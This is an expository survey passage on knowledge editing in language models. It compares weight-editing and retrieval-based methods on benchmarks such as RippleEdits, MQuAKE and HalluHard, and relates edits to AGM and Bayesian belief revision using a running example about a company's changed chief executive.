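*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, the first large test of an edit's consequences. It contains 5,000 edits, each with several kinds of follow-up question. In the Norvik example, one question would ask where Norvik's chief executive was born, which combines the new fact with an older one about Rey. Others would refer to Norvik by another name, or check that the model's answer about its headquarters had not changed. The researchers asked a question only if the model already knew the other facts it required, so a failure pointed to the edit rather than to missing knowledge. ROME, MEMIT and MEND often failed to carry a change through to its consequences, and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better overall.

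Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) built the MQuAKE benchmark from chains of two to four facts. An edit changes one or more facts in a chain, and the question names only the start of the chain, as in "What is the nationality of the head of the company that makes this pump?" They tested the 2021 model GPT-J and counted a question as answered if the model got any of three wordings right. The unedited model answered about 43% of the original questions. After being edited with ROME or MEMIT, it recalled more than 90% of the new facts individually but answered fewer than 10% of the questions that depended on them.

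*MQuAKE-Remastered* (2025) found that in some settings up to 76% of MQuAKE's questions or reference answers were faulty. One cause was combining many edits in a single test. Suppose one item replaces Lind with Rey at Norvik, while another has a question about a supplier whose largest customer is Norvik and a reference answer based on Lind. Each item is correct alone, but when a tester applies every edit to the same model, the second item's reference answer becomes wrong.

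Scores remained low on the corrected data. Jung and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B answered 7.9% of the multi-step questions correctly after editing with AlphaEdit and 18.4% after editing with GLIME. It scored 6.0% with GRACE, but GRACE's edits almost never affected the model's free answers, so this is roughly what the unedited model would score. By that comparison, AlphaEdit's edits contributed almost nothing to multi-step reasoning. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar, at 8.1% with AlphaEdit, 7.9% with GRACE and 16.8% with GLIME.

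Jung and colleagues also gave the models multiple-choice questions with four options: the old answer, the new one, an unrelated one and "uncertain". Llama-3.1-8B chose the new answer 63.3% of the time after editing with GLIME and 43.4% after editing with AlphaEdit. Removing the preference training from GLIME barely changed its reliability, from 83.0% to 82.6%, but lowered its multiple-choice score from 63.3% to 1.4%. A model can thus usually state a new fact on request and still fail to use it to choose between options.

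### Updating from one edit to a whole dataset

Ren and colleagues, who supplied the formulas for the four usual tests, presented a broad comparison of editing methods at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their main experiments used four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They checked the results on Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B. The methods included ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, finetuning, MEND and WISE, as well as GRACE and SCR, which store new facts outside the original weights. SCR finds relevant facts in a text store and adds them to the prompt. The edited models answered in their own words, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference answer.

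Each editing method was tested after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after the whole dataset. No weight-changing method came near the almost perfect single-edit scores of earlier papers. As edits accumulated, scores fell sharply for most of these methods, and those of ROME and MEND dropped to nearly zero on every measure. AlphaEdit was the most stable of them. After all the ZsRE edits, its scores on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 69.5 for reliability, 55.5 for generalization, 8.4 for locality and 8.6 for portability, each out of 100. The model usually gave the new answer to the edited question but rarely answered questions about the consequences of the edit correctly.

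The results for the reasoning model show how to read the locality figure.

| Method | Reliability, single edits | Reliability, all edits | Generalization, all edits | Locality, all edits | Portability, all edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 36.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43.0 | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 |
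| WISE | 8.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| GRACE | 31.0 | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 |
| SCR | 85.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

An unedited model should score 100 for locality under the published formula, which compares a model's answers with those of the unedited model. It scored 15.5, which means that the test actually compared answers with a reference. AlphaEdit's 8.0 is therefore about half the unedited model's score, which is serious damage but far less than a fall from 100 would be. Every reliability and generalization score in the table is a whole number, which suggests that the test had about 100 questions. With so few questions, AlphaEdit's apparent improvement from 43 to 46 is probably noise, but the difference between AlphaEdit and SCR is much too large to be noise.

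The reasoning model failed in a way that tests of a single next word would miss. After an edit, it could produce the right next token, yet its written reasoning often went back to the old fact. For example, a model edited to name Rey might begin its reasoning by recalling Lind's years at Norvik and end by naming Lind. In other cases, the model kept its reasoning coherent by inventing a plausible explanation for the new answer, or it lost track of the question. Ren and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may store knowledge in a more distributed form and depend more on long chains of context. A simpler explanation is that a longer answer gives the model more chances to recall associations that the edit left in place.

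Several editing methods also made the reasoning model worse at mathematics. After 10 edits, average accuracy had dropped by 2.7 points with ROME and by 8.4 with RECT, a variant that limits the size of each change. After 100 edits, it was close to zero with both. MEND reduced it to zero within 10 edits. AlphaEdit was again an exception and kept accuracy close to the original even after 100 edits, sometimes slightly above it. AlphaEdit did much worse on edits that described whole events, each of which changes several facts at once.

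SCR outperformed every weight-changing method in these tests, but Ren and colleagues present it as a reference point rather than a direct competitor. It is slower because it has to search its store and process a longer prompt. Its portability score of 45.3 also means the model failed on more than half of the consequences, even with the new fact in its prompt.

### Why a small change might do wide damage

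Ren and colleagues explain the collapse by the geometry of the hidden states. Each hidden state is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the points spread widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. They call this uneven spread dimensional collapse. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the spread in the widest direction was more than 100 million times that in the narrowest.

Let s_k be the typical size of the model's signal in direction k, and c_k the distance an edit moves a hidden state in that direction. The relative change is

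R_k = |c_k| / s_k.

Suppose an edit moves a hidden state by 0.1 in each of two directions, where the typical signals are 10 and 0.01. The relative change is 0.01 in the first direction, which later layers would hardly register, and 10 in the second, where the disturbance is ten times as large as the signal. A change that is small overall can therefore overwhelm the weakest signals. If successive edits push the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to their number. (AlphaEdit's projection does not prevent this, because it protects directions among a layer's inputs and these are directions among its outputs.)

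The formula is simple arithmetic and certainly correct, but the claim that distortion in weak directions ruins the model needs evidence, since later layers may ignore those directions. Ren and colleagues say that a large R_k indicates a structural risk and does not by itself imply that the model will fail. As support, they report that reliability fell as the median R_k rose, with rank correlations of −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME. But R_k and the damage both grow with the number of edits, so almost anything else that grows with that number would also correlate with the damage. For AlphaEdit, the correlation was weak (−0.20) and not statistically significant.

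Other measurements in the same paper fit the theory poorly. After one edit to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, R_k exceeded 1 in nearly all 4,096 directions with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, but in at most 14 with MEND. Yet MEND is among the first methods to collapse and AlphaEdit is among the last. The average disturbances from ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit also agreed to two decimal places at five of the seven layers measured, although the three methods compute different weight changes. This suggests much of the measured disturbance came from something the runs shared other than the edits. The theory may still be right about why weight changes spread, but these data don't establish that. Ren and colleagues call the theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say their results are not a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

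### Methods that survive long sequences

Three papers from May, September and November 2026 argue that long sequences of edits need not ruin a model.

| Paper | Edits in sequence | How it scores answers | Questions about consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (May) | 20,000 to 2 million | Matching tokens | Two-step questions |
| Jung and colleagues (September) | Up to 5,000 | Teacher forcing and free answers | Multiple-choice and multi-step |
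| Liu and colleagues (November) | 10,000 | Whether the target is the most probable answer | None |

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied editors that rescale each gradient using running averages from all earlier edits. They found that early edits can make later ones more successful, because the averages become more accurate as edits accumulate. Their method, StableEdit, adds a warm-up period and a fuller form of rescaling. After 500,000 edits from WikiBigEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 72.4% on the edited questions and 66.9% on rewordings, up from 24.9% and 35.5% before editing. In a separate test of up to 30,000 edits, its scores on five standard language tasks stayed close to the unedited model's.

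Edit counts are hard to compare across tests because some tests make edits in batches. StableEdit made 100 edits at each step, so its 500,000 edits changed the weights 5,000 times, half as many times as 10,000 edits made one at a time. Batching may explain why AlphaEdit still scored 86% after 20,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in the same paper, while its performance on a similar model dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits in Jung and colleagues' test, which made edits one at a time. AlphaEdit's results also depend on the model, since it scored zero on Mistral-7B after the same 20,000 edits.

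In one of the paper's central experiments, Ma and colleagues removed the rescaling from StableEdit, and all five scores on Mistral-7B fell to within 0.03 points of the unedited model's. They describe this as a dramatic collapse, but the edits had no effect on the model, probably because the step size suited only rescaled gradients. A fairer comparison would have chosen a new step size for the version without rescaling.

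StableEdit partly meets the objection about consequences. After about 17,000 edits, Mistral-7B answered 37.2% of WikiBigEdit's two-step questions, up from 29.9% before editing. Its score on the direct questions rose from 39.1% to 78.9%, so only a small part of the new knowledge carried over to the two-step questions. Ma and colleagues acknowledge the objection to token matching but leave it to future work, and the gaps that Jung and colleagues measured make it hard to guess what StableEdit would score on free answers.

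Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that MEMIT can make 10,000 edits at once with little harm but fails after about 2,000 when it makes them one by one. After each new edit, their method uses running totals to compute the weights that a single batch of all the edits so far would have produced. They also prove upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows with the logarithm of that number for methods that only protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, and stays constant for the new method.

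After 1,000 edits from CounterFact, made one at a time, Qwen3-8B preferred the target answer for 98.8% of them. After 10,000 edits, the figure was 91.3%. Over the same period, the score on reworded prompts fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, and accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The size of the weights in the most affected layer grew by a quarter and was still rising at the end, though more slowly.

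These results, like those of Jung and colleagues, are evidence that weight editing does not have to destroy a model's general abilities. After the whole MQuAKE sequence, the model edited with GLIME scored 41.2% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 39.0% for the unedited model, and its score for following instructions fell only from 53.2% to 48.6%. Collapse therefore seems to result from particular methods, including most of those that Ren and colleagues tested, rather than from weight editing in general.

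The new methods don't close the gap in how models use edited facts. Liu and colleagues report no test of an edit's consequences, and they list "superficial editing", in which the output changes but the model can't reason with the new fact, as an unsolved problem. GLIME, which was tested most strictly of the three, more than doubled AlphaEdit's score on multi-step questions but still failed on more than 80% of them. None of the three papers scores questions about the past, so they don't show whether a model updated to name Rey would still say that Lind ran Norvik in January.

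Liu and colleagues' guarantee holds only for edits to one layer, or to several layers with independent targets, and assumes exact arithmetic. In the fastest version of the method, accumulated rounding errors lowered success on CounterFact to 81.2% after 10,000 edits. A version that recomputed the weights from the original model each time matched the batch result of 91.3%. As in a MEMIT batch, two edits to the same fact would produce a result near their average, unless the engineer subtracts the earlier edit from the running totals.

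None of these three papers tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the largest in Ren and colleagues' study had 14 billion. Jung and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that their edits were to unrelated facts. Real updates are often about the same company, so they share nearly the same key and can interfere with one another.

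## Keeping new facts outside the weights

An engineer can also update a model without changing its weights, by storing the sentence "Norvik's chief executive is Tomas Rey" as text and adding it to the prompt when a question calls for it. SCR (selective contextual reasoning), which outscored every weight-changing method in Ren and colleagues' tests, is one of the simplest versions of this idea. He, Song and Sun (2025), in *Knowledge Updating?*, describe how it works:

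1. The engineer adds each new fact to a memory as a sentence.
2. When a question arrives, a small retrieval model compares it with the stored sentences and picks the few that are most similar.
3. The language model reads those sentences and either names the one that best matches the question or replies "no relevant fact".
4. If it named a sentence, it receives that sentence and the question in a new prompt and answers. Otherwise it receives the question alone and answers as it would have before.

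The third step is needed because similarity does not reliably indicate relevance. He and colleagues found that questions about other attributes of an edited subject closely resemble the stored sentence, so "What does Norvik make?" would probably retrieve the note about Rey.

SCR was tested on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using two datasets of edits. Locality was at least 94 out of 100 in every case, but portability, the score for an edit's consequences, was only 26 to 49. Reliability on one dataset was 52 with Llama-2 and 92 with Llama-3.1, although both used the same retrieval model. Changing the retrieval model lowered the average score by less than three points. Most of the difference between the two therefore seems to come from how well the language model recognizes and uses the right sentence.

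### Which questions retrieve the note

The table shows SCR's procedure applied to Norvik. The example assumes that the memory also holds thousands of other notes, that the model's weights still make Ada Lind the more likely answer, and that Norvik's chief executive signs its annual report.

| Question in April | Does the note bear on it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs Norvik? | Yes | The model accepts the note and answers "Rey" |
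| What does Norvik make? | No | The model rejects the note and answers from its weights |
| Who ran Norvik in January? | Not without a date | The model may accept the note and wrongly answer "Rey" |
| Who signs Norvik's annual report? | Yes | The model may reject the note and answer "Lind" |
| Who runs the largest pump maker in Oslo? | Yes, if that is Norvik | The retrieval model misses the note, and the model answers "Lind" |

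The annual report is the hardest case to fix. The note is about who holds a post and the question is about a signature, so the model will use the note only if it connects the two. A relevance check is likely to treat this question much like the one about Norvik's products, since both name the company but ask about something other than its chief executive. A looser check would include the note for the annual report question, but also for some questions where it is irrelevant. SCR's low portability scores are consistent with this difficulty.

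The question about Oslo fails earlier because it doesn't mention Norvik. A system could first ask the model which company is meant and then search the memory again, but SCR searches only once. It also gives the model only one sentence, so it would do poorly on the questions in CRAFT that combine two edits.

More detailed notes solve some of these problems. With the note "Tomas Rey has been chief executive of Norvik since March, when he replaced Ada Lind", the model can answer the question about January too. If Rey leaves in November, the engineer can add an end date to this note and write a new one, without the interference that a second edit to the same weights can cause. But if the old note is left unchanged, the memory will list two current chief executives, and SCR's prompts don't indicate which note is newer.

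### Training a model to apply updates

Finetuning may help a model use facts supplied in its prompt. *Learning to Edit* finetuned models on 60,000 examples that paired updates with questions they affect and questions they don't. These questions appeared both with and without the update in the prompt. Half of the prompts with an update contained only the right one. The other half also included one or two similar but irrelevant updates, to prepare the model for retrieval mistakes.

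When Llama-2-7B-Chat received the right update in its prompt, it gave the new answer 75.0% of the time before this training and 99.9% afterwards. Portability rose from 54.2 to 86.7 and locality from 48.2 to 80.6. Locality reached only 65.5 when the researchers left out the training examples with questions the update didn't affect, so training needs to cover ignoring updates as well as using them. These scores are not comparable with SCR's. ROME scored 97% on single ZsRE edits in the same tests, far higher than in stricter tests, so the scoring was probably lenient.

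The new facts stay outside the weights, but the training changes the weights, which can have side effects. *Learning to Edit* reported the same average score on six general tests before and after training. But Jung, Lee and Lim (2026), in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression*, found that Llama-3.1-8B's score on the trivia test TriviaQA fell from 52% to 5%. Some of that drop may come from a change in how the model words its answers.

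*KEDAS* (Tang, Yang and Wu, 2025) limits such side effects by training only an adapter, a set of extra weights that the system can switch off. If a separate classifier finds that a retrieved note is relevant, the system turns the adapter on and supplies the note. Otherwise, the original model answers. KEDAS also stores each fact in several wordings, including a reversed one such as "The company Tomas Rey runs is Norvik", so that the system can retrieve it for more questions. Tang and colleagues published a later version of KEDAS in their 2026 paper introducing CRAFT.

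In the 2025 tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave the new answer to 99.6% of edited ZsRE questions with both KEDAS and *Learning to Edit*. KEDAS scored 90.5 on locality and 71.4 on portability, compared with 55.5 and 66.7 for *Learning to Edit*. Results for the other models and datasets followed the same pattern, so KEDAS's main benefit is leaving unrelated answers unchanged. However, Tang and colleagues trained its classifier on the training portions of the same datasets they used for testing, which gave it an advantage.

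### When the note and the weights disagree

The prompt may name Rey while the weights still favour Lind. LightEdit, the method that Jung, Lee and Lim propose, weakens the influence of the weights on the answer's first token. A classifier first selects the relevant notes. LightEdit then scores each possible first token x as

score(x) = log p(x | notes, question) − α log p(x | subject, relation).

The second probability comes from the model without the notes, and α sets how strongly it counts against a token. The paper describes this as suppressing the old answer. The formula does this only if it is applied to every candidate token, because the logarithm of a probability is negative and applying the formula to the old answer alone would raise that answer's score.

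Suppose the model gives 53% probability to "Ada", 45% to "Tom" (the start of "Tomas") and 2% to an irrelevant token when the note is in the prompt. Without the note, the probabilities are 90%, 0.1% and one in a hundred million. Taking exponentials turns each score into the token's probability with the note, divided by its probability without the note raised to the power α. At α = 0.2, "Tom" scores 1.79, the irrelevant token 0.80 and "Ada" 0.54, so the model begins with the right name. At α = 0.5, the irrelevant token scores 200 and "Tom" only 14, because strong suppression favours tokens that were very improbable without the note.

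After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3.1-8B, reliability was 89.8% without suppression, 95.4% with suppression at α = 0.2 and 86.9% at α = 0.5. The notes and the classifier were the same each time, so the 5.6-point gain at α = 0.2 suggests that the weights had sometimes been overriding the notes. The classifier mattered more for unrelated questions, where removing it lowered locality from 99.7% to 46.1%. Jung, Lee and Lim report no separate score for portability.

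Other evidence suggests that models usually follow the prompt, but not always. Before its training in *Learning to Edit*, Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to give the supplied answer a quarter of the time. Old knowledge in the weights may not have caused every failure, since in one published example a model with the update in its prompt produced meaningless fragments instead of the old answer. *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon* (Pinter and Elhadad, 2023) cites a test in which GPT-3 was given current information and often used it properly, but still often wrote text based on outdated knowledge.

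All these models except GPT-3 are small, so the rates may not apply to current assistants. A model that accepts 99.9% of supplied updates is also easy to mislead, so safeguards have to control who can write to the memory.

### Should anyone edit a model's facts?

Pinter and Elhadad argue that developers should not treat language models as editable stores of facts, however well an editing method performs. Some of their premises have held up better than others.

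Proponents of keeping new facts outside the weights first argue that language models store facts poorly. In a 2019 test, the best model's top answer was right about 26.5% of the time, and later work found that models do badly on facts that rarely appear in their training text. Models also contradict themselves and cannot reliably support their answers. The claim about accuracy is dated, because Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of a hard set of questions correctly without tools. The weakness on rare facts is more lasting because it follows from how models learn.

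Their next premise is that training doesn't optimize for truth. If most people wrote that Los Angeles was the capital of California, a model trained on their text would be expected to repeat the mistake. Some questions also have no right answer to insert. Asked which government agency faked the moon landing, a model should challenge the assumption that it was faked, and replacing one agency with another would not help.

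The paper's title refers to scale. Wikidata listed over 107 million notable items in October 2023, and facts change faster than anyone can edit them one by one. Editing only the important facts requires an engineer to decide which ones are important, which introduces bias. Edits may also damage obscure facts, which testers are unlikely to check. Methods that can make hundreds of thousands of edits weaken the objection about speed, but someone still has to choose which facts to include.

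Pinter and Elhadad argue that nobody can expect model editing to update everything that follows from a changed fact. Even in systems built from explicit logical statements, keeping beliefs consistent after a change can be NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. They conclude that model editing will at best do this approximately. They would limit editing to uses such as studying how models work, and keep facts in an outside store, where an update is an ordinary database change and the model can cite the source of a fact.

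The argument about consequences applies to outside stores too. If the store also contains the sentence "Ada Lind signs Norvik's annual report", adding a note about Rey does not correct it. A person can find and fix that sentence much more easily than an association in the weights, but the logical problem remains. Pinter and Elhadad accept that retrieval leaves some problems unsolved, including how to tell whether an answer came from the store or the weights.

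Hase and colleagues are also critical of current editing, but they reply that the research is necessary because models in use should be able to learn new facts and people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. The annual report example supports this view, because when the system finds no relevant note, it answers from its weights, which still contain Lind's name. However, current weight edits do even worse than SCR on such indirect questions. This is a good reason to look for better methods, but not to rely on the existing ones.

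### What each approach costs

Updating facts through retrieval is almost instant, while editing the weights is slow. Unlike weight editing, though, retrieval adds a little time to every answer. In Jung, Lee and Lim's measurements, AlphaEdit, which edits weights, took 13.9 seconds to make an edit and 0.184 seconds to answer a question. The editing time for LightEdit, which uses retrieval, rounded to zero, but it took 0.202 seconds to answer.

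At these speeds, LightEdit's extra 0.018 seconds per answer add up to the time of one AlphaEdit edit after about 770 answers. With 1,000 edits, LightEdit takes less total time than AlphaEdit until the model has answered about 770,000 questions. A busy chatbot would soon pass that number, but a company's internal assistant might never reach it. SCR probably adds more time per question than LightEdit because its relevance check uses the full language model instead of a small classifier. Ren and colleagues found that no method they compared did well on both editing time and answering time.

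These methods also require preparation. The training in *Learning to Edit* took about nine hours, and ROME and MEMIT need statistics about stored keys that can take hours or days to compute. KEDAS uses a commercial model to reword each new fact. Many users can only add new facts through the prompt, because they use proprietary models whose weights they cannot change.

### What web search fixes

With web search, the model reads pages that other people maintain instead of the engineer's notes, so nobody has to record Rey's appointment specially for it. Search works very well for short factual questions. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that GPT-5-thinking with search scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, close to the maximum possible because about 3% of the benchmark is faulty.

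*HalluHard* is a harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming. Another model writes two follow-up questions for each conversation, and the tested model must cite sources for its factual claims. Outside programming, an automated judge reads the cited sources, including PDF files. It counts a claim as a hallucination if the reference is wrong or the source does not support it, so a true claim with a bad citation also counts. For programming, it looks for invented packages and functions.

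Search lowered the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode from 53.8% to 38.2%. But GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly on legal questions, from 33.5% to 35.6%, as did Opus 4.5's on programming, from 25.7% to 29.0%.

| Model | Wrong reference | Claim not supported by source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
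| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, both models mostly cited real sources, but those sources still often didn't contain the claims attributed to them. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. In the Norvik case, a model might correctly cite the company's March announcement and then add a detail about Rey's career that isn't in it.

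Mistakes can also persist within a conversation, because each new prompt includes the model's earlier replies. Fan and colleagues found that 3 to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. If an assistant names Lind before it searches, her name becomes part of the prompt.

These rates are weak evidence of whether search keeps a model current. The research papers date from 2023 or earlier and the medical guidelines from before 2023, so the test mainly measures how well models use sources. Search can also help only when the assistant uses it. Both models now have successors. In a check of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time on whether a source supported a claim.

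Developers' documents describe two other ways to keep models current. One is to put notices in the system prompt, as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5. This works for only a few facts, because each one takes up space in every prompt. The other is to train new models on later text, so facts that earlier models had to get from the prompt may now be in the weights.

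## Knowledge editing as belief revision

An engineer who edits a model to name Tomas Rey instead of Ada Lind as Norvik's chief executive usually wants more than one answer to change. The model should also say that Rey signs the annual report, but still say that Norvik makes pumps. Philosophers and logicians were studying which other statements should change in such cases long before language models existed. Their field, belief revision, asks how a rational agent should change its beliefs on learning something new. Research on knowledge editing has adopted the field's goal of keeping a body of knowledge consistent as new facts arrive, and it faces the same unsolved problems.

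### The AGM theory

The dominant theory is called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, it represents an agent's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi suggested reading K as what the agent is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

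- Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p and its consequences and removes nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p, removes p, along with enough other beliefs that p no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision, K \* p, adds p and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. To accept p, the agent first gives up its negation, ¬p, and then adds p:

K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

Six postulates define a rational revision, and most have a rough counterpart among the four usual tests of an edit.

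| Postulate | Requirement | Nearest test |
|---|---|---|
| Success | The revised beliefs include the new sentence | Reliability |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences lead to the same revision | Generalization |
| Inclusion | Nothing enters except what follows from the old beliefs and the new sentence | Locality |
| Vacuity | If the new sentence contradicts nothing, the agent loses no old beliefs | Locality |
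| Closure | The revised beliefs include all their consequences | Portability |
| Consistency | The revised beliefs don't contradict one another, unless the new sentence contradicts itself | None |

The postulates don't determine which old beliefs to give up. Suppose an agent believes that Lind runs Norvik and that Norvik has only one chief executive. Together these imply that Rey doesn't run it, so the agent must drop at least one of them before accepting that he does. Dropping the first gives the result the engineer wants, but it is equally consistent to drop the second and conclude that Norvik has two chief executives. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", so that the agent keeps those with more explanatory power. The agent would then usually keep a general rule about how companies work over a single fact about Lind. But an edit request contains no such ranking,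 and none of the editing methods in the earlier sections uses one.

Two agents with the same beliefs can also be right to revise them differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Abe, Bob and a vote on steel subsidies, but the example also works with Norvik. Abe has read that Lind runs Norvik and, separately, that she signs its annual report. Bob has read that she runs Norvik, and that she signs the report if and only if she runs the company. Both believe that she signs it. When they learn that she no longer runs Norvik, Abe still believes she signs the report, while Bob concludes that she doesn't. A portability test would mark Abe wrong, even though a model that learned the two facts from unrelated pages is in the same position as Abe.

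Edits written as triples can't express contraction. Suppose the only newsletter that reported Rey's appointment admits that it made the story up. The engineer should now withdraw the claim without asserting that somebody else runs Norvik, but a triple always needs an object. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) studies cases where a claim loses its support but nothing contradicts it, using evidence in the prompt.

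Philosophers also disagree about what contraction should preserve. Under AGM, an agent that gives up a belief and later readopts it also regains every other belief it lost with it. Suppose a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then finds out that the book is a novel and stops believing that she had any children. A reliable source later says that she had a child. The reader would then have to believe again that she had a son and a daughter, although the only evidence for either was the novel.

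### Degrees of belief

In AGM an agent either believes a sentence or doesn't. Bayesian theories instead give each statement a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the agent believes it. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and the agent responds to evidence E by conditionalization, which sets its new credence in any statement A to its old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E)

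One argument for obeying the laws of probability is the Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent considers fair but is certain to lose money on. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives an example with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 in two outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. If an agent has credence 0.6 that Lind runs Norvik and 0.5 that Rey does, it should be willing to pay 0.60 for a ticket worth 1 if Lind runs the company and 0.50 for one worth 1 if Rey does. The two tickets cost 1.10 together and return 1, so the agent loses 0.10 whichever of them is in charge.

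Bayesian theories fill some of the gaps in AGM. Conditional probabilities determine how much each related belief should change, so the agent needs no separate ranking of beliefs. Instead, it needs a prior credence for every statement and a conditional probability wherever one statement bears on another. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase et al.) uses Bayesian theory as its standard and lists twelve open problems, several of which remain even for a perfect Bayesian agent.

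### What an edit request leaves open

What an agent should conclude from a new fact depends on its background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", so a green apple seems to be evidence about the colour of ravens. The strength of that evidence depends on how many objects the agent thinks it hasn't yet seen. Suppose it is 50% confident that all ravens are black, and otherwise expects exactly one non-black raven among N unseen objects. It then examines one of those objects and finds a green apple. Its confidence rises to 100% if N is 1 and to 67% if N is 2, but hardly changes if N is a million.

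Two models could therefore draw different conclusions from Rey's appointment and both be rational. A model that associates a new chief executive with a dismissal should become less confident that Lind is still on the board, while one that associates it with a planned succession need not. A tester would have to find out what a model assumed before marking its answer wrong. Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had done this.

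Some facts could be true in several ways. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else. The philosopher David Lewis proposed choosing the possible world most similar to the actual one, and AGM has an equivalent version in which the agent moves to the closest worlds where the new sentence is true. If the American and Canadian worlds are equally close, the agent should believe only that the two men share a nationality. A language model must still assign some probability to "American" after "Obama's nationality is", and nobody knows what that probability should be. The same problem arises when an ordinary edit, such as "Lind no longer runs Norvik", removes a fact without replacing it.

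Other edits have consequences that nobody could list. If a model is edited to believe that the moon is made of cheese, it is unclear whether it should also believe that the Apollo astronauts brought back cheese and reported it as rock. No engineer needs this edit, but Hase and colleagues argue that testers should check editing methods on the hardest cases, which are changes to a model's most central beliefs. However, when more beliefs depend on the edited one, it is harder to say what should replace them.

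An edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" also comes without a source, supporting evidence or a surrounding conversation. A Bayesian agent can't respond properly without some idea of the source. Suppose it is 90% confident that Lind runs Norvik and 10% confident that Rey does. It then receives a message naming Rey, which would have a 50% chance of arriving if he ran the company. If the message is an official filing that would have only a 1% chance of appearing if Lind were in charge, the agent's credence in Rey should rise to 85%. If it is an anonymous post that would have a 40% chance of appearing if Lind were in charge, the credence should rise to only 12%. The triple is the same in both cases, so whether a model should accept or resist an edit depends partly on information that editing datasets leave out.

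Finally, tracing consequences takes computation that an agent could use for something else. People usually think about something puzzling for a while and then move on, a strategy that the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing. An AI agent handling Norvik's orders would also have to decide when to stop checking its beliefs and ship the pumps. Hase and colleagues knew of no comparison of editing methods that held computation constant, so a method might appear more coherent only because it used more computation.

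### A world with an answer key

Even simple edits lack reference answers when their consequences are only probable. If biologists discover that a new species is a vertebrate, for example, experts could reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and averaging their answers might hide two opposed camps. Hase and colleagues therefore built an artificial world, based partly on Wikidata, in which they could calculate the correct probability.

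The ideal Bayesian agent learns by counting sentences, some of which are wrong. Suppose it has read nine sentences about where a woman studied. Eight name university A, one names B and none names C. The agent adds one to each count so that no option starts at zero, which gives 9, 2 and 1. Its credence that she studied at C is therefore 1/12, or about 0.08.

An edit to C counts as n more observations of C. For the published results, the researchers used the smallest n that raised the new answer to at least 0.95. In this example,

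(1 + n)/(12 + n) = 0.95, so n = 208.

The edit should also change the agent's beliefs about her occupation. Suppose 10% of A's graduates are politicians, 20% of B's and 70% of C's. For each university, the agent multiplies its credence that she studied there by the share of that university's graduates who are politicians. The sum of the three products is the probability that she is a politician.

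| University | Politicians among graduates | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.75 | 0.04 |
| B | 20% | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| C | 70% | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| **Probability that she is a politician** | | **0.17** | **0.67** |

The edit mentions only a university, but it should make the woman four times as likely to be a politician. The size of the change depends on the weight of the evidence, and one ordinary sentence naming C would raise the probability only to 0.21. The edit has about 23 times the weight of everything the agent had read about her education, which makes sense only if the edit comes from a very reliable source.

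### The experiment

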